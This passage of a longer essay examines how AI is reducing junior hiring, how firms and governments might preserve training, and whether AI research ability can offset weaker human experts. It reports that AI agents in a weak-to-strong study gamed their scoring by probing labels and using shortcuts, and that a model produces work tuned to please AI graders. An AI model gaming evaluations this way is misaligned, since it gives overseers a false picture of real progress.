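All these models suggest trouble at the start of careers, and American payroll data show some. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no widespread job loss across the economy.

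The gap was about 13% in the study's first version, in August 2025, and 16% in the second, in November 2025, and it has grown since. In the second version, the change showed up mainly in employment, not pay, and was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. Leaving out technology companies didn't change the result. DeBardeleben notes that the gap comes mainly from lower hiring, and that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the data without claiming that AI caused the change.

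There are other explanations for the fall in junior hiring. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), a review of the evidence, cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that jobs exposed to AI also tend to be jobs that people can do from home. When they accounted for this, the link between AI and lower junior hiring weakened. A study of 110 economies found that job advertisements for exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but the fall was not significantly larger for junior jobs.

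Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't avoids some of these problems, since interest rates affect both. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment didn't change. But some firms may have adopted AI because they already planned to hire fewer people.

Results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, without a clear fall in total employment. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, points to falling employment in computer programming in both France and the United States, even though the sector's output is growing, and expects this to affect young entrants. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, also sees a slowdown in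 youth employment but warns that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

Employment in Canada grew between November 2022 and December 2025 both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that weren't, according to a Statistics Canada analysis described in Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Growth was weaker for people under 30. But later Statistics Canada research found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that AI isn't the main cause in Canada.

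Rost and Stephany instead asked employers what they would do. In mid-2026, they had managers at 1,435 German firms imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or complex, meaning that it required judgment and knowledge of the context. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of an entry-level employee for complex work. They also rated human oversight as slightly more important for such work, by 0.15 points.

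The managers answered about an imagined situation, so their answers don't show how many juniors firms will hire. But the answers suggest that managers want to replace simple tasks, not juniors as such. A junior who gets complex work may be safer, though they will have had less practice with the simple work that used to come first. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of both juniors and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger fall for juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that hiring of experienced staff would rise.

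### From fewer juniors to fewer experts

A 19% gap in junior employment between jobs more and less exposed to AI doesn't mean that there will be 19% fewer experts. Some young people who can't find exposed jobs will take less-exposed ones, which widens the gap. If employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and rose by 10% in less-exposed ones, the gap would be 18%, nearly twice the fall.

Many juniors also leave before they become experts. Suppose 30 out of every 100 used to reach a senior position. If firms now hire only 81, they will still get 30 seniors as long as 37% stay. Firms might keep that many by choosing juniors more carefully or giving each one more attention. They might also hire more juniors again in a few years, when they notice a shortage of experienced people, but those juniors will need years of training.

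Juniors who still get hired may learn more or less than before. Westby and colleagues, whom Rost and Stephany cite, found that the junior software jobs still on offer required more experience and problem-solving. People in these jobs may face difficult decisions sooner, but with less debugging practice if agents do most of the debugging.

Payroll records don't show any of this. Fan makes a similar point about records of AI use, which mostly show people applying expertise they already have, not whether they are gaining more. Most of the youngest workers in the American data won't reach senior positions until the 2030s. To find out sooner, researchers could follow juniors from one employer to the next, record how skilled their mentors are, and test every year or two what the juniors can do without AI. Young people who end up at weaker firms would be especially worth following, because in Ide's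 model the number of junior jobs could recover while the quality of training kept falling.

### Paying for training

If employers train too few people because others get the benefit, governments can share the cost. Singapore's SkillsFuture programme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Garicano in Silicon Continent. He presents this as a way to change firms' incentives but gives no evidence that it has produced more experts. A firm could collect the refund for a course that teaches little, because a certificate is much easier to check than good judgment.

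Subsidies can also be expensive because firms receive them even for juniors they would have hired anyway. For example, if a subsidy of 20% of pay raises the number of juniors from 81 to 100, the government pays the equivalent of 20 salaries to create 19 jobs, so each job costs it slightly more than a full salary. This may still be worthwhile if the training is valuable enough, but it is a reason to subsidise only jobs where juniors work closely with skilled people. Ide suggests subsidising such jobs or supporting programmes like medical residencies.

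A general tax on AI could do harm because, in Afrouzi and colleagues' model, it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks. They find that the best policy taxes the profits from automation and subsidises spending on new tasks, both at the same rate. Tax officials would struggle to apply this policy to a research company, where the same agent may replace a junior's work and help set up a new project on the same day.

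Firms could also recover the cost of training from the people they train. Kellogg Insight mentions agreements under which apprentices work for lower pay for an extended period after training, as well as government grants and loans. Garicano suggests that competitors share the cost through industry-wide groups. An agreement to stay directly addresses Becker's problem, but it also binds the junior to the firm even if the training is poor.

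### Giving juniors something to practise on

Money won't help if the juniors then spend their days watching agents work. DeBardeleben describes a proposal by Richard Mitchell, based on aviation and nuclear control, to build "manual gates" into automated work, where a person does the task by hand so that the organisation keeps the skill. A research team could reserve every tenth failed experiment for a junior to diagnose before an agent looks at it.

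Beane's observations support reserving real work for juniors, since the residents who became competent had found ways to work near the limit of their ability. He recommends real work over simulations because people need to make mistakes and recover from them. The bankers who kept juniors in the analysis show that this can succeed, though it is slower and riskier. An AI lab could reduce the risk by starting juniors on small experiments, where a mistake wastes an afternoon rather than a month of computing time. No trial has compared teams with and without reserved tasks, so nobody knows how many a junior needs.

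Simulations cost less and can't harm a patient or a project. The trial by Kumar and colleagues described earlier, in which AI coached people as they practised difficult conversations, is the best evidence that simulated practice can work. A conversation is easier to simulate than an original research problem, though. Some of Beane's successful residents also used simulators extensively, but they operated on patients too, so their success doesn't show that simulators are enough.

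Research companies already have good material for simulations. Juniors could work through the past engineering problems that Anthropic uses to test its models, and compare their diagnosis with the real one. They would get quick feedback, and could work through a year of a company's failures in a few weeks. These exercises would teach them less about choosing problems, because somebody has already decided what each case is about.

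Employers could also change the entry-level job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a career path for call centres in which newcomers start by handling calls alongside AI, then take the cases it can't resolve. Later they evaluate the quality of its answers, design its conversations and finally supervise operations. Juniors would learn mostly from correcting AI's work. The study leaves open whether firms will pay for this or hire fewer people instead.

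Garicano argues that people who know too little to notice AI's mistakes compete with AI because they can't supervise it. As AI improves, newcomers need to know more before their corrections are useful. Garicano and Rayo therefore want universities to teach students enough to correct AI before they start work, with more emphasis on general principles and on judging AI's output. This would move part of the cost of training from employers to students and taxpayers, and universities would have to teach some of the judgment that people have so far mostly learned on the job.

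## Can AI's strength on parts of the work make up for weaker human experts?

A company may gain from automation even if its experts lose skill, because the loss may be small compared with the gain. If an agent does half of a job ten times as fast, the people doing the other half could become noticeably worse at it and the company would still get more done overall. Simple arithmetic shows how much skill they would have to lose to cancel the gain.

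### How much skill could a researcher afford to lose?

The researcher in the earlier examples used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week and now codes ten times as fast, so the same coding takes 2 hours. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that this researcher has also become worse at planning and interpreting experiments, which make up the other half of the job. If the job needs both halves in fixed proportion, the whole gain disappears when the second half takes 38 hours instead of 20, a fall of about 47% in productivity on that half.

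People can afford to lose more if fast work can partly replace slow work. The general formula for uplift covers this case once the human half gets its own speed, k, measured as a share of its old level:

U = [0.5 × 10^(s−1) + 0.5 × k^(s−1)]^(1/(s−1))

| Elasticity s | Uplift with no loss of skill | Uplift if the human half is 20% less productive | Fall in the human half that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
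| 0 | 1.82x | 1.48x | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.31x | 1.94x | 65% |
| 1 | 3.16x | 2.83x | 90% |
| 2 | 5.5x | 5.4x | No fall is large enough |

A 20% fall is about as large, in relative terms, as the drop in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres. A detection rate isn't the same as productivity, but the table suggests that a loss of that size would leave most of the gain intact.

A larger loss could build up over a career. In the earlier made-up example of research taste as a stock, halving a person's practice eventually halved their taste. If planning and interpreting suffered in proportion, the researcher would be slightly less productive than before AI at s = 0 (0.95x) but 2.2 times as productive at s = 1. Faster coding would hardly help at s = 0, because even if AI made coding 100 times as fast, a fall of just under 50% in the other half of the work would cancel the gain.

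The table also understates the harm from weaker judgment. It treats this only as slower work on half of the job, but a researcher who picks worse problems also wastes the coding done on them. If poor choices lower the value of everything the researcher produces, a 45% fall in that value cancels the gain at s = 0. At s = 1, a 68% fall cancels it, rather than 90%.

The argument that AI can make up for weaker human experts is strong if they lose a modest amount of skill, but weak if they lose a lot of judgment. It would be much stronger if AI were taking over the judgment too.

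### AI is getting better at choosing experiments

*TasteVal* is the most direct evidence that this is happening. In its tests, Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one processor, and at least two experts attempted each problem. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40 hours got a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

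By contrast, the models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no sign of acceleration. The likely reason for the difference is that scores rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly at the end. Suppose that, late in a run, the score grows only with the fifth root of the compute used. A model whose score is 18% higher than the expert's at every point will then reach the expert's final score with 2.3 times less compute. So a model can be much more efficient than the expert but finish with only a modestly better score. That efficiency is still very valuable to a company that is short of processors.

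Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a program could score in minutes, but real research rarely comes with such a score. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores. But if hiding the score does halve the multiplier, the models lose only one doubling, or about three months of progress on the recent trend.

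Some of the models' weaknesses were in judging results. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. A supervisor who knew this could tell the model to repeat its runs, but one who had never been fooled by a lucky run might not think to do so.

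Models are also improving slowly at predicting how experiments will turn out, a skill that would let them skip many experiments. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the present trend they won't close 90% of it until around October 2030.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions. Most of the best work from both groups combined known methods. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether people or models would be better at inventing a method, and none about which would choose the better problem.

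### Better advice, if you know when to take it

Researchers also make many smaller decisions about what to try next. Anthropic studied these in sessions from early 2026 in which its staff worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

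Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor, so even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of beating it. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The judge was itself a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions from other Claude models, and nobody carried out the suggestions to see whether they worked.

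These two results show why a researcher's own judgment still matters. If half of 100 decisions were detours and half were strong moves, then at the rates Anthropic found, the model would have the better idea in about 42 cases (32 of the detours and 10 of the strong moves). A researcher who could always recognise the better idea would improve those 42 decisions and spoil none, while one who always followed the model would improve the same 42 but might make the other 58 worse. The model would have the better idea more than half the time only if detours made up more than about 68% of all decisions.

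Less skilled researchers take more detours, so they have more to gain from the model's advice, but they are probably also worse at telling which advice to reject. Anthropic's test can't show which effect is larger, because researchers didn't get to see the suggestions and choose which to follow.

### Can many ideas replace good ones?

AI might also make up for weak judgment by trying far more ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. A teaching method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

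Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% of it in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents had several advantages. They worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. They could invent methods, while the people adjusted existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Some worked out the correct labels for individual examples by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Others noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and used that instead of the weak teacher.

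The results carried over to new settings only in part. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on a much larger model in Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could be noise. They suspect their simple implementation was the reason. Anthropic also says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measured success.

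People contributed a little judgment by giving each agent a vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The hints seem to have worked by keeping the agents on different ideas, and choosing nine different directions takes less skill than choosing the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore think it debatable whether such research needs taste or just diversity.

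An AI agent can make up for having worse taste than an expert by trying more ideas, if each attempt takes few resources. Suppose that 20% of an expert's ideas would work, but only 2% of an agent's. The expert would have an 89% chance of finding at least one good idea in ten attempts, and the agent would have an 87% chance in a hundred.

But somebody then has to find the good ideas among the bad ones. Suppose that a test passes every good idea and also, by mistake, 5% of the bad ones:

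| | Ideas tried | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 83% |
| Agent | 100 | 2 | 4.9 | 29% |

Most of the agent's apparent successes would be false, even though it had found just as many real ones. With a more reliable test that passed only 0.1% of bad ideas, about 95% of its successes would be real. Trying many ideas can therefore make up for weaker judgment about which ones to try, provided an accurate test is easy to run. Without such a test, trying more ideas increases the need for people who can tell real results from false ones. Anthropic similarly expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in AI safety research.

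Anthropic also argues more broadly that AI's weak research taste matters less than people think, because breakthrough ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If agents do that work, people can spend most of their time setting directions, and each person will steer far more work than before. This is plausible, but someone who directs ten times as much work also wastes ten times as much when they choose the wrong direction.

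### Whole problems in physics and mathematics

AI can now solve many complete research problems without human help. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while an expert from a neighbouring field would take much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. It got 46 right without internet access, so it had apparently memorised much of the literature.

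In several cases the researchers marked Astra wrong, then consulted the specialists and found that the mistake was in the specialist's solution. On problems like these, a physicist whose calculating skills had faded would lose very little by relying on the model.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher applies known techniques to extend a known result. Many contributors wrote theirs by changing the setting of a calculation they had already published. In real research, a calculation like this comes late, after someone has found a good question and turned it into something calculable. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier question that is just as interesting. In the researchers' experience, current agents do this poorly, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues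 say they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences. The only problem Astra missed required working backwards from slightly imprecise data to the equation behind it, which is closer to this less tidy work.

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond routine work. In October 2026, OpenAI released its agents' solutions to 372 long-standing problems. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that these included 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking. One result was a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The model mostly worked from a single prompt, and the average solution took about three hours' worth of computing.

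This is the best evidence that AI can make up for weaker human experts, because AI solved problems that the strongest experts had failed to solve. Chandra and colleagues mention that some people who prompted such solutions had no formal training in mathematics.

The number of solved problems is a limited measure of progress, though. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes faster discovery in mathematics as likely but counts from existing lists as crude. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 open problems, and they solved roughly 9% of them. The company didn't say which problems the agents failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). People had already judged all of these problems worth solving, so the results show little about AI's ability to choose new ones.

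Some mathematicians think the choice of problem and the struggle with it matter more than the answer. After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, an editor at Quanta Magazine, who says that people invent tools and notice connections while they struggle with a problem, and that AI skips to the end. But people can still learn from a finished proof. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that researchers took the main technique from a May 2026 AI disproof and used it a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

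### Does open-ended work lag behind?

There is good evidence that AI performs better on problems with checkable answers than on open-ended work. Chandra and colleagues note that agents could calculate as well as world experts in theoretical physics but had not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field. Reviewers also rejected both of the open-ended manuscripts in the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, an early assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. This is one blogger's view, though it draws on other users' reactions.

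It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the older and newer models lost a similar share of their efficiency, so there is no sign that the newer one depended more on having a score. But the models still knew a hidden score existed, and somebody had still chosen the problem, so this was only a small step towards open-ended research. A growing gap would also partly reflect measurement, because researchers can easily count solved problems but have no agreed way to measure an improvement in choosing them.

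The evidence so far suggests that AI can make up for experts' weaker skills in calculating, proving and running experiments towards a fixed goal. It would help much less if they had lost skill at choosing goals or noticing a misleading result.

### Who checks the work?

Even if AI did nearly all the research, somebody would have to decide whether to believe the results, and people may learn to judge them by doing the work they are now handing to AI. DeBardeleben argues that scientists need long experience of instruments, failed runs and imperfect data before an unusual result surprises them. Chandra and colleagues point out that some of the problems in their paper would until recently have made good first projects for young physicists. Supervisors can still set these problems as exercises, but students no longer get an original result from solving them.

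A weaker checker does more harm when AI is wrong more often. Suppose an agent completes 50 pieces of work, and an expert would catch 90% of its errors while a less skilled person would catch half. If the agent makes one mistake, as Astra did in *TheoPhysEval*, the expert misses 0.1 errors on average and the weaker checker misses 0.5. If the agent gets half of the work wrong, the expert misses 2.5 errors and the weaker checker misses 12.5. Human skill therefore matters most in open-ended work, where AI is least reliable. The calculation assumes that people catch rare errors as easily as common ones, but Bainbridge's observations of plant operators cast doubt on that.

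Formal proof checking can remove much of this problem in mathematics. The proof checker Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its own precise language, so nobody has to follow the whole argument to know that it is valid. Checking by hand takes far more work. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems, according to Johnson in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

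OpenAI supplied formal proofs for 127 of its 372 solutions. Zvi reports that the company soon withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Three is a small number, but the withdrawals show that people still have to check manuscripts without Lean proofs for mistakes.

A mathematician also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, since a program can correctly prove the wrong statement. Reading a statement is much easier than checking a hundred-page proof, so mathematicians who had lost some skill could still make this check. But Lean can't show whether a theorem is interesting, and it can't check claims that nobody can state in formal language, such as whether a drug works.

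AI reviewers can check a wider range of work, but less reliably. Anthropic's would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Using several reviewers helps less if they miss the same errors, and DeBardeleben notes that models that share training data can share the same faults. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 2.7% will get past all three. But if all three miss the same 20% of errors, at least 20% will get through, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spots can't lower that minimum. Zvi also finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted.

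People caught the shortcuts in the weak-to-strong project, although none of the researchers had predicted them. Testing each method on data from a different source, an obvious safeguard, didn't catch all of them because some of the shortcuts worked there too. But Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have. If that remains true, a few good experts can supervise a lot of AI research. Wen and colleagues expect checking to get harder if people train agents only to get results, since the agents may then find methods that nobody can follow.

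In laboratory science, some checks depend on things outside the computer. DeBardeleben accepts that capable AI will reduce the work needed for validation, because much of it is reasoning. But somebody has to know whether an instrument is working normally and whether a specimen is typical. An institution also needs a person who can answer for the decision to act on a result.

Most of the people who now check AI's work learned their jobs before agents could do them, so any shortage of judgment will appear only gradually, as they lose their skills or retire. By then AI may judge open-ended research well enough that the shortage won't matter. If it doesn't, employers will need experts who take years to train.

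They can guard against this without giving up much of the speedup. Suppose the researcher in the first example keeps doing a tenth of the coding by hand to stay in practice. At s = 0, the work that used to fill a week then takes 23.8 hours instead of 22, and the overall speedup falls from 1.82x to 1.68x. The practice saves time overall if it prevents a fall of more than about 8% in the researcher's productivity at planning and interpreting. Nobody yet knows whether doing a tenth of the coding by hand is enough to prevent that.
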